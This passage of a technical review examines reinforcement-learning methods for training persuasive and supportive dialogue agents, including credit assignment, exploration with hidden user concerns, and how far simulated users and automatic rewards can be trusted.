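Suppose the caller is equally likely to pitch or ask a question. Pitching leads to a sale 20% of the time and asking 50% of the time, so $V$ is 35%. But "Is there anything about switching that worries you?" leads to a sale 60% of the time, while "Which provider are you with now?" does so only 40% of the time. If the caller chooses the weaker question, the strategy gets a credit of +15 points and the wording gets −10. The model can then learn to keep asking questions but to ask better ones. With a single advantage for the whole reply, it would learn only that this question was 5 points better than average.

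A single replay provides little evidence about a strategy. Replaying the same user removes differences between users, but the rest of the conversation still varies by chance. If asking leads to a sale 60% of the time and pitching 20%, as in the example with ten choices, the difference is 0.40, but an estimate of it from two conversations per strategy has a standard error of 0.45. The replays become useful when the critic learns from many of them. CSTPO generates 15,000 to 30,000 extra continuations per task over the course of training.

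The model itself learns only from the original conversations. If the caller pitches and a replay shows that asking a question instead would have led to a sale, the replay improves the critic's estimate of what questions are worth, but it doesn't directly make the caller more likely to ask one. The better estimate helps to judge the wording the next time the caller asks a question.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on each of the three standard tasks, after supervised training on human conversations and conversations generated by GPT-5.5. They also tested two reduced versions of CSTPO on the same 100 cases per task.

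| Version | Emotional support | Persuasion | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | .582 | .420 | .440 |
| CSTPO without the two-level estimate | .549 | .380 | .389 |
| CSTPO without the user's hidden state | .605 | .440 | .477 |
| Full CSTPO | .624 | .460 | .491 |

Without the separate estimates for strategy and wording, reinforcement learning left the model worse than before on all three tasks. Any single comparison could be due to chance. In persuasion, for example, the full method, CSTPO, succeeded in four more cases out of 100 than supervised training alone, less than the standard error of about seven. It is better evidence that the methods ranked in the same order on all three tasks, and that CSTPO also raised the scores of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from .494 to .555, .350 to .410 and .321 to .435.

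The model fell below its starting point, probably because the shared critic made training unstable. Imprecise credit alone should slow learning, but it shouldn't consistently push the model in the wrong direction. The experiment therefore shows that CSTPO needs its two-level estimate, but not that every simpler method would fail. Ma and colleagues did not test GRPO with a final reward on these tasks.

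### Better credit or better resources?

These methods often use information or computation that the simpler methods lack. The table compares each method with the closest test that keeps these resources equal.

| Method | Extra information in training | Extra computation | Gain with equal resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | A judge's score for every turn | No extra conversations | 4.6 to 7.9 points on EMPA |
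| DuCA | Rules that score every reply | Critics for two kinds of reward | 0.3 percentage points in conversion |
| Norm-ITPO | None | An extra reward model | 3.4 to 7.5 points, with equal numbers of conversations |
| AT-GRPO | None | About 12 times as many simulated turns | Not tested |
| CSTPO | The simulated user's hidden state | 7 or 13 conversations per starting situation | Not tested |

The best evidence that better credit assignment helps comes from Norm-ITPO and MICA. Norm-ITPO beats methods that use the same final results, and the test with random shares rules out the simplest alternative explanation. MICA beats a method that receives the same turn scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the turn scores added 18.6 points, while MICA's way of using them added 7.9. For the three other models, MICA's method added at least as much as the turn scores did.

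A fair test of AT-GRPO would give GRPO twelve times as many conversations, or as many as it could complete in the same time. In the example with ten choices, going from 8 calls to 96 would reduce the standard error from 0.32 to 0.09 without changing the method. AT-GRPO might still do better, because a reply that lowers the user's interest now but raises it later would score poorly under this version of GRPO, however many conversations were sampled.

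During training, CSTPO's critic can see the simulated user's beliefs and feelings, which the model can't. This hidden information explains only part of CSTPO's gain over supervised training, because CSTPO kept between half and three quarters of that gain without it. Extra conversations alone are also unlikely to explain the gain, since the version without the two-level estimate seems to have used the same replays and did worse than the starting point. A simple method with a stable critic and the same number of conversations might have matched CSTPO, but that comparison is missing.

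## Can reinforcement learning find moves the model never tries?

Even perfect credit assignment can reward only replies the model has given. If the caller never asks what worries the user, training cannot reward that question. Reinforcement learning relies on the model trying good moves by chance, and getting it to do so is called the exploration problem.

### When every conversation in the group fails

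Suppose a passive model wins over a certain kind of user in 2% of conversations. GRPO has it hold eight conversations from the same starting point. The chance that all eight fail is

$$0.98^8 \approx 85\%$$

All eight attempts then receive the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the probability that every attempt in a group fails as $(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the success rate and $K$ is the group size.

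| Success rate | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | almost never |

At a 2% success rate, another 14% of groups of eight contain exactly one success. The successful conversation gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so GRPO learns from such a group, but it also reinforces moves that only coincided with the success.

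Experiments on mathematics show the same problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines problems that a small model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished on these problems, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on 64,000 problems with eight attempts at a time. For many hard problems, no attempt succeeded over a long stretch of training, and a weaker model had more of these problems.

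Larger groups help but require more compute. *EP-GRPO* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, detects tied groups and samples replacements. This avoids wasted updates but shifts training towards users the model can already sometimes persuade.

Developers can also give failed conversations different scores. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to persuade simulated users, running a group of four conversations for each situation. When the reward came only at the end, all four conversations got the same score in a growing share of groups. They added a reward for making the user more receptive from one turn to the next, which let the model learn from most of the tied groups. On 120 test scenarios, the share of users who fully accepted rose from 35.8% to 52.5%. When they doubled the weight of the new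 reward, the share was 30.0%, so the gain depends heavily on that setting.

A model can also succeed often and still rarely or never try the better move. The caller who pitches without asking about the customer's worries makes a sale in 20% of calls, so 83% of its groups contain at least one sale. If it does ask in one call out of 100, and half of those calls end in a sale, only about one group in 25 contains a sale that followed a question. Nearly all of its training then compares lucky pitches with unlucky ones.

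### What if the model knows the user's worries?

In May 2026, Zhang, Gao and colleagues at the delivery company Meituan published *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, a study of calls much like the invented caller's. Models tried to recruit merchants for a paid promotion or enrol couriers in a rush-hour bonus scheme. Each call lasted at most 20 turns, and a language model played the merchant or courier.

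Every simulated user has several latent concerns, up to six, drawn from a list of 89 for merchants or 78 for couriers. The list specifies what would resolve each concern and what the caller could do to make it worse, such as promising too much. The user's willingness can rise meaningfully only when the caller makes progress on a concern, and the user accepts only if the caller has dealt with enough of them.

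In a pilot study, researchers measured acceptance and proactivity for models including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Neither sixteen attempts per case nor training with GRPO changed the results much. When the researchers told the same models the user's concerns, both measures rose a lot.

This result follows partly from the simulator's rules, because the concerns decide whether the user accepts. A model with the list therefore knows what it has to do to win. But small models were able to use the list, which the rules didn't guarantee, so their weakness isn't mainly an inability to word a persuasive reply.

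Zhang and colleagues go further and write that "no amount of sampling or reward shaping" can recover the ability that the concerns unlock. Sixteen attempts can't show this, because a model that succeeds in 2% of conversations fails sixteen times in a row 72% of the time, and even one that succeeds in 17% fails all sixteen one time in twenty. Training also involves far more attempts. One pass through the study's 10,000 training users, with eight conversations each, produces 80,000 conversations, so a move that the model makes in one conversation out of 1,000 would turn up about 80 times.

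The small shift in the pilot is also puzzling. In the main test, untrained Qwen3-8B persuaded 26% of merchants. If every attempt had a 26% chance, at least one of sixteen would succeed 99% of the time, which would be a huge shift. Perhaps most simulated users accept or refuse almost regardless of what the model says. GRPO's groups would then usually tie, which would help explain its small gains. Or perhaps the chart shows something other than the chance of at least one success. If users are equally persuadable, only about 9% of groups fail completely, and the more likely obstacle is that the model rarely tries the moves that work.

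### A teacher with inside information

The team's training method, SI-AVPO (Simulator-Induced Asymmetric-View Policy Optimization), has two parts. One is self-distillation, but here, unlike in the earlier experiments on lost conversations, the teacher has information that the student lacks: the list of the user's concerns. The student holds the conversation without the list, and training then moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's by minimising

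$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \phi_t \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the text so far, $c$ the list of concerns, $N$ the number of tokens and $\phi_t$ a weight that depends on the turn. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Every token provides a lesson, even if all eight conversations fail.

The student can't learn what a new user is worried about before the user gives any sign of it. With this measure, the best it can do is to match the average of the teachers it might have had:

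$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the concerns $c$ given the text so far. In the example of the caller's four equally common worries, a teacher who knows the worry can go straight to the contract or the price, and has little reason to ask. The student therefore learns to open with each of the four subjects in a quarter of calls. This is the blind pitch, which succeeds 20% of the time. Once the user gives a hint, the average shifts towards the right subject. So in theory, this training teaches a model to guess common worries and react quickly to hints more than it teaches it to ask.

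The other part of SI-AVPO adjusts the credit for each turn according to how the user's willingness changed:

$$A_k = A \, z_k \, m_k \, e^{\tau z_k}$$

$A$ is the call's ordinary GRPO advantage, and $m_k$ is the size of the change as a fraction of the largest change in the group. The sign $z_k$ is +1 if the change fits the outcome, such as a rise in a successful call, and −1 if it doesn't. The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula favours turns whose change fits the outcome.

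Suppose two calls out of eight succeed, $\tau$ is 1, and a reply raises willingness by half the largest change. The reply's credit rises from 1.73 to 2.35 in a successful call and from −0.58 to 0.11 in a failed one, so the model no longer learns to avoid a good reply just because the call went wrong later. A turn that leaves willingness unchanged keeps the ordinary advantage. This protects a question that helps only later, but it also protects an idle remark, as with MICA. If all eight calls fail, $A$ and the credit for every turn are zero, so the model learns only from the distillation.

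### How well did it work?

The table shows results for 200 new simulated users per task. Three language models scored proactivity from 1 to 5.

| Caller | Merchants who accept | Couriers who accept | Proactivity with merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26.2% | 22.2% | 2.18 |
| with PPO | 26.8% | 24.8% | 2.26 |
| with GRPO | 30.5% | 24.7% | 2.51 |
| with DAPO | 34.3% | 28.7% | 2.41 |
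| with SEAD | 36.3% | 33.5% | 2.63 |
| with SI-AVPO | 48.5% | 44.3% | 3.18 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 34.7% | 22.8% | 2.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.8% | 43.2% | 3.09 |

SI-AVPO scored 12.2 points higher with merchants than SEAD, an earlier method for training service agents through a curriculum. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved even more with SI-AVPO, from 20.2% to 46.3% with merchants.

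DAPO, which replaces tied groups, scored between 1.5 and 4 points higher than GRPO across both models and both tasks. DAPO also makes other changes, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much ties matter. But if ties were the main obstacle, replacing the tied groups should have helped more.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, did about as well as the trained Qwen3-8B, without the list of concerns or any special training. It also played the user in these tests, so as a caller it was talking to a copy of itself, which could have helped or hurt it. A sufficiently capable model can apparently lead these calls from a prompt, without access to the concerns. Using the concerns is a way to get similar results from a small model, which Zhang and colleagues consider more practical for live calls because of cost, delay and data protection.

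They also trained Qwen3-4B on merchant calls with parts of the method missing.

| Training | Merchants who accept | Concerns resolved | Proactivity | Communication | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 22.5% | 1.90 | 2.23 | 2.15 |
| Final result only (GRPO) | 28.0% | 28.4% | 2.17 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| Final result and willingness | 34.5% | 35.4% | 2.35 | 2.81 | 3.01 |
| Distillation, larger teacher without concerns | 32.8% | 37.6% | 2.39 | 2.66 | 3.01 |
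| Distillation, same model with concerns | 38.7% | 44.6% | 3.23 | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| Distillation with concerns, and final result | 42.2% | 46.7% | 3.14 | 3.01 | 3.21 |
| Full SI-AVPO | 46.3% | 51.9% | 3.11 | 3.25 | 3.56 |

The larger teacher was Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters as the student but was given only the conversation. Its student was much less proactive than the student of the small teacher with the list of concerns, and merchants' acceptance rate was 5.9 points lower. For teaching initiative, the list mattered more than the teacher's size. But the paper doesn't report how well Qwen3-32B handles these calls itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles them well without the list, so it might have been a better teacher than either.

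Distillation alone scored highest on proactivity but much lower than the full method on communication and logic. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting caller as overly aggressive because it pushes proposals and neglects the user's reactions, as one would expect when a student model copies the confident moves of a teacher model that is given the user's worries. Rewarding the final result and the changes in the user's willingness made the caller more attentive, and more merchants accepted.

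### The same idea can also fail

Four months later, Su, Kumar and colleagues at Amazon found in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) that this kind of distillation can make a model worse than no training. They trained models on AppWorld, a test in which a model writes code to carry out tasks in nine simulated apps. The teacher had a short instruction that another model had written with the help of a reference solution. Qwen3-8B's average score was 12.3 without training, 25.6 with GRPO and 5.3 with distillation. Adding a little distillation to GRPO brought the score back down to 12.3.

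In one example, the student finished a task in two confident steps, as the teacher did. But it searched the wrong part of the music app, declared the task complete before it had calculated anything, and submitted a variable that didn't exist.

Su and colleagues use the same instructions differently. If most of the eight attempts at a task fail, the model tries eight more times with the instruction in its prompt, and ordinary GRPO trains on those attempts. This gives the model successes to learn from that it would otherwise rarely have had, without making it imitate a better-informed teacher. The method raised Qwen3-8B's score to 27.4 and Qwen3-4B's from 10.6 with GRPO alone to 16.7. The model can still apply what it learned when the instruction is removed, because the instruction usually determines very little of an attempt. In 78% of the successful attempts at tasks that the untrained model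 couldn't solve, only one turn depended strongly on the instruction.

Two differences may explain why distillation helped with phone calls but did harm here. First, the phone calls draw on a fixed list of concerns that recur across users, and users reveal them as they talk, so the student can eventually work out much of what the teacher knew. An AppWorld instruction can contain the name of the exact function a task needs, and the student may have no way to learn that name. Second, a wrong guess on the phone may lose only a little goodwill, while a wrong function can ruin the whole task. Neither study tests these explanations. Trying Su's method on the phone calls, by giving the caller the concerns only during practice, would show whether distillation is needed there.

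### Does training create abilities or sharpen them?

Zhang and colleagues say that GRPO only re-weights what a model already does, which is one side of a wider dispute about RLVR. Researchers on both sides rely on pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 20 has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@$k$ unchanged for large $k$, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

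*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that on several mathematics tests, trained models did better than their untrained versions with few attempts but worse with tens or hundreds. Training had apparently made the models concentrate on fewer approaches. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that pass@$k$ counts correct answers even when the reasoning is faulty, and that more attempts give a model more chances to get the answer by luck. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models did better at every $k$.

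Work from 2026 supports both sides. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. So the model first began to solve new problems and later became more reliable at solving them.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the decisions that training changes. Training with GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the untrained model's likeliest solutions even more probable recovered none of the gain on these problems, so training did more than amplify existing probabilities. But training also narrowed the range of solutions.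 With 256 attempts per problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

For conversation, the most relevant tests are those in which each step depends on the previous answer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Qwen2.5-7B to search for information. They gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence. It solved 77 before training and 81 after. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training adds abilities on such tasks in particular, but the evidence is thin. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance, and it also gained five and lost one on questions whose searches were independent. Some of the gained questions may also have been ones the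 untrained model could already solve, but only rarely. A model with a 2% success rate on a question would fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to copy expert solutions to the same practice questions solved only 73. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitation model didn't, and missed only one that it did.

Training can also teach a model to solve new problems if it starts from what the model can do alone or with a little help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little guidance from a teacher let a model solve some problems it had always failed, and that ordinary training could then build on these successes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by improving steps that a model can already take until the model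 can chain them together.

The disputed distinction matters less for the caller than it might seem. Any current chat model can ask "What worries you about switching?" A caller that went from asking in 1% of calls to asking in all of them would have learned nothing new by the pass@$k$ standard, yet its sales rate would rise from about 20% to 50%. That improvement depends on whether the question comes up often enough in training for the reward to reinforce it.

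### Does the model lack skill or knowledge?

A model that does well once it knows the user's worries might still be a poor planner, because a good planner would also find out what those worries are. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately with a game. A persuader had to get another player to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. In one version, the other player was a bot that decided based only on its values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

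OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from April 2025, succeeded in 65% of about 200 games when it knew what the bot valued and believed. When it had to find out for itself, it succeeded in 6%, no better than chance. Human persuaders succeeded in 22% and 29%, respectively. o3 asked nearly five questions per game, compared with the humans' six. But it also revealed twice as many facts as they did (5.3 against 2.5), and revealing everything loses this game. So asking isn't enough unless the model also adapts what it says to the answers. Moore and colleagues note that weak memory or the bot's unhelpful manner could also explain the result.

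With people instead of the bot, the model could often persuade without the missing skill. When human players acted on values the researchers had assigned them, o3 persuaded 51% without knowing those values and 66% when it knew them, a difference that could be chance. It asked less than one question every two games in the harder version. People may have volunteered information that the bot didn't. When players acted on their own opinions, the figures were 43% and 94%, but the higher one comes from only 18 games, and the difference isn't significant under looser rules for excluding games. Newer models may also be better at finding things out.

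Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model to get this knowledge by asking. The persuader that Liu, Shen and colleagues trained never saw the user's hidden profile, and it opened about 80% of its conversations with a question about the user's concerns. Liu and colleagues write that it learned to ask before arguing without explicit instruction. However, the prompt for every persuader in the study included the advice "Diagnose first", and one of the rewards came from a judge that looked for open questions early on. So the move came from the prompt rather than from training, which taught the model when to use it and what to do next. The prompt alone wasn't enough, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same advice and fully persuaded only 25.8% of users.

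Developers can also use hidden information to write the questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete profile of a user's preferences, generate questions that the profile answers, and remove those answers from it one at a time. They then train a model to reverse the process by asking questions that fill in an almost empty profile. They report that the model became much better at drawing out preferences, moving from broad questions to narrow ones. If the caller were known to fear long contracts, this method would produce an example of a question that reveals the fear, whereas a teacher who knows about the fear mostly demonstrates how to respond to it.

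## Can a conversation be scored, and can a simulated user be trusted?

The training methods in the last few sections all need to score how a conversation went, and nearly all of them rely on a simulated user to do it. If the caller earns a reward for each sale, a program can reliably check whether the simulated customer said yes, but not whether a real customer would have. So a reward can be wrong either because the check gives the wrong result or because the simulated user behaves unlike a person.

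### From a booking to an opinion

Researchers reward outcomes ranging from database entries to a language model's assessment. The table ranks five of them by how much interpretation they require, from least to most.

| Outcome | What decides the reward | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A booking made | A comparison of the final database with the expected one | Other acceptable bookings, and how the user felt about the service |
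| A price agreed | A number, once it is clear that both sides accepted it | How the buyer got that price |
| A donation promised | A reading of the donor's words | Whether the donor pays |
| An emotion improved | A score from a simulated user or another model | Whether a person would feel better |
| A good rating | A language model's opinion of the transcript | Whatever that model overlooks or likes too much |

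Even tasks early in this ranking require interpretation. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, even for prices, a language model first reads the finished conversation and reports what the two sides agreed. A fixed formula then computes the reward. A donation requires more judgment, because the model must decide whether a vague promise counts and whether the donor made it freely.

A strict automatic check can also miss part of what makes a conversation successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service models for airlines and shops. A program marks each conversation as a success or failure by comparing the final database with the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those marked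 as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement comes from the program, which accepts only one final state and can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. But participants couldn't see the database, so some of them may have believed that a wrong booking was right.

The least strict check also did poorly. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its overall scores were higher than the participants' by 18% of the scale.

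### Can a program verify an emotion?

In July 2025, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, extended the idea of verifiable rewards to emotional support. Their simulated user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it reasons about how the reply made it feel, writes down these thoughts, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and answers. The conversation ends when the user reaches the goal, when the score falls to zero or after ten turns. If $e_T$ is the last score, the reward for the whole conversation is

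$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

The training used 500 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on a test of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time. Accuracy on a mathematics test hardly changed, going from 77.8% to 76.6%. The model gave more praise and showed more empathy, but still rarely gave advice.

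Wang and colleagues call the score verifiable because the simulator derives every change in it from the persona, the goal and the conversation, and outputs its reasons. This makes the score traceable and perhaps consistent. But a consistent score can still be wrong, and here there is no real person whose feelings could be used to check it.

The best available substitute is a correlation from earlier work, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which the emotion score agreed well with an established questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. That supports using the score to compare ordinary models. It gives weaker support for training on the score, because a model in training may find replies that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly but that would do little for a person. The main test can't reveal this, because DeepSeek-V3 plays the user there too. In everyday chat, which the training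 didn't cover, the trained model scored 62.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, so the two were close only in the kind of conversation the model was trained on.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on more demanding users, who expressed their feelings and needs less openly and accepted fewer of the model's approaches (33% instead of 52%). Only one of the two versions of the model had to reason before each reply.

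| Training | Score with the usual users | Score with demanding users |
|---|---|---|
| Usual users, with reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Demanding users, with reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Usual users, without reasoning | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding users, without reasoning | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with demanding simulated users made the models worse even at dealing with demanding users. This is probably an exploration problem, because demanding users gave the models few successes to learn from. So developers can't make a simulator more useful just by making it harder to please, even if real people are hard to please.

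### Planners that learn their simulator's tastes

A simulated user who responds too well to one kind of message will teach a planner to rely on that kind of message. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners for this effect on the three standard tasks. PPDPP and TRIP train a small planner on simulated conversations, GDP-Zero searches through possible continuations, and DPDP, the method from *Planning Like Human*, combines a trained planner with search. Three language models took turns writing the replies.

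Huang and colleagues used two measures. One is entropy, here calculated over strategies instead of tokens, so it is zero if a planner always picks the same one. The other is a bias score based on the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies some rankings of players in sport. It treats each choice as a contest between the strategy the planner picked and the one that suited the moment, and gives every strategy a strength $p$ such that

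$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A strategy four times as strong as another would win 80% of their contests. The bias score rises as the strengths become more unequal. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three tasks and three language models.

| Method | Bias score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt to choose a strategy | 1.18 | 1.81 |
| ProCoT | 1.39 | 2.91 |
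| PPDPP | 2.09 | 1.00 |
| TRIP | 2.01 | 1.15 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| DPDP | 1.43 | 1.52 |

The two planners that rely on training alone are clearly more biased and less varied than a plain prompt. In the most extreme case, PPDPP with GPT-4.1 on the persuasion task, entropy fell to 0.26, so the planner used a single strategy more than 90% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that all four planners are biased, but the evidence is mixed for the two that search. In emotional support, both had lower bias scores than the plain prompt did, regardless of the language model used.

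A narrow choice of strategies isn't necessarily wrong, since one strategy might be the best. To find out where the preferences come from, Huang and colleagues had three language models play the planner's side, the user and the critic that assigns rewards, in all 27 combinations. They then measured how similar the choices of strategy were, with 1 meaning identical. In bargaining, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 when they replaced the model behind the planner's side or the critic, but only 0.2 to 0.4 when they replaced the simulated user. In emotional support, replacing the user lowered it to between 0.1 and 0.3. Planners that adapt to their users should differ somewhat, but if replacing GPT-4.1 with Qwen as the user leads to such different strategies, at most one of the two planners can have learned what works best on people.

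When Huang and colleagues gave the simulated users varied personalities, the bias score rose in all 36 combinations of planner, task and language model, although the difference was not statistically significant. They suspect that a described personality makes a user more predictable. For example, a user labelled "logical" may always respond to appeals to credibility, which a planner can exploit.

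### What simulator designers have checked

Two of the simulators from earlier sections came with tests. Ma and colleagues tested whether their simulator, Cog-Sim, responds more strongly to better arguments. They saved the simulated user's state at one moment and gave it messages at four levels of strength. In persuasion, the messages ranged from weak evidence to relevant evidence and concrete proposals. In bargaining, the buyer only asked about the price at the first level, offered 95% of it at the second, offered 98% or 99% at the third, and immediately offered the full price at the fourth.

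A language model scored how far the simulated user changed or gave way, from 0 to 3. From the weakest to the strongest level, the average score rose from 0.60 to 1.55 in emotional support, from 1.12 to 1.87 in persuasion and from 0.23 to 2.01 in bargaining. Prompt-based simulators changed less on the first two tasks, and in bargaining they gave way sharply only at the full price. A language model also rated Cog-Sim's replies more natural than theirs in every comparison.

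This rules out a simulated user who accepts or refuses everything, which would make training useless. It doesn't show that arguments sway the simulated user as much as they would sway a real person. If real donors hardly responded to the strongest argument, Cog-Sim would be far too easy to persuade and would still pass. Ma and colleagues plan to calibrate the simulator with human data.

Zhang and colleagues compared their Cognitive User Simulator, which gives every merchant or courier hidden concerns, with an older one that varied only outward traits such as politeness. In 500 calls with each, the new simulator produced 72 distinct topics, compared with 8 for the older one, and the share of the three most common topics was 14.4%, compared with 56.2%. Three experts from the business, who didn't know which simulator they were reading, found a reason in the conversation for 94.8% of the new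 simulator's final decisions and 71.4% of the older one's. The older simulator often ended a call after an empty remark such as "I received it."

The new simulator's greater variety follows almost directly from its design, because it draws on a long list of concerns. The result on decisions is more informative, but real people also end calls for no apparent reason. The company had over 100,000 records of real calls, which it used to set the simulator's style and pace. The same experts could have judged a sample of those records. If they had found reasons for only 80% of the real decisions, the new simulator would be too rational.

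Zhang and colleagues also had six different language models play the merchants from the same descriptions. The untrained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B persuaded almost none of the merchants played by DeepSeek-V3.2, but 20% and 26% of those played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The acceptance rate therefore depends as much on the simulated user as on the caller, and it can't predict how many real merchants would sign up. The gains from training were more consistent. Acceptance rose with all six simulators, by an average of 15.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 13.8 for the larger, so the callers learned more than the quirks of one language model. But all six simulators followed the same rules about what resolves a concern, so any error in those rules would affect all of them.

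### Simulated and real users side by side

Several studies from 2026 replaced simulated users with people. In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues compared human participants with 31 simulated users, using GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, and seldom complained when something went wrong.

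An earlier study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate varied between 67% and 76%. The study also gave 18 of the shopping tasks to people in four countries. On tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of participants in the United States, and on tasks it had solved three times out of five, it succeeded with 39%. Part of this apparent gap between simulated and real customers comes from how the study sorted the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent probably failed some of the tasks every time by chance.

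The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap grew to 19 points. Testing with a single simulated customer does not reveal these differences.

Prompting alone may not make simulated users behave like real ones. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search system wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Prompting for shorter messages changed such averages, but a program could still tell simulated sessions from real ones about as well as before. Only changing the simulator's weights closed the gap. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their own findings, and the simulator's overall resemblance to real users got worse by their measure.

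*AppWorld-UL* (2026) provides evidence that simulated users can be realistic. Researchers read 312 replies from a simulated user and found only four that a person wouldn't plausibly have given. But that user mainly answers questions from a known set of facts, which is much easier to simulate than deciding whether to trust a caller. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also points out that each conversation may seem realistic even though simulated users as a group behave differently from real ones, a problem that reading replies one at a time can miss.

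### Do people benefit from the training?

A simulator used for training has to produce a model that works better with people, even if it doesn't resemble them in every respect. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this. They trained the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO in conversations of up to five turns, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on what people had written to chatbots. Language models judged the conversations in both cases. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

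The assistant trained with the role-playing user earned increasing rewards during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the more human simulator 58.1% of the time, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. On an automatic test built from real requests, personas made the role-playing user more useful for training, but neither personas nor a larger model made it as useful as the more human simulator. The type of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no clear difference in mathematics or programming, where the user's reactions matter less.

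This is the clearest evidence that gains in simulation can vanish with people, but it doesn't show that they always do. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that invents personas and improves them by comparing their behaviour with that of real users. Training an agent with these personas raised its success with live users by 23% over the default. Personas based on how people behave therefore seem more useful than the personality types Huang and colleagues tried.

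Two of these studies seem to disagree about simulators trained on human messages. Suh and colleagues got their best assistant using one, while Zhou and colleagues found that a similar simulator, UserLM-8B, resembled people less than most ordinary language models did. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement. A τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions, which a small model trained to imitate chat messages does badly, but a user with a loose goal in an open conversation doesn't have to. A simulator that suits one kind of conversation may therefore fail in another.

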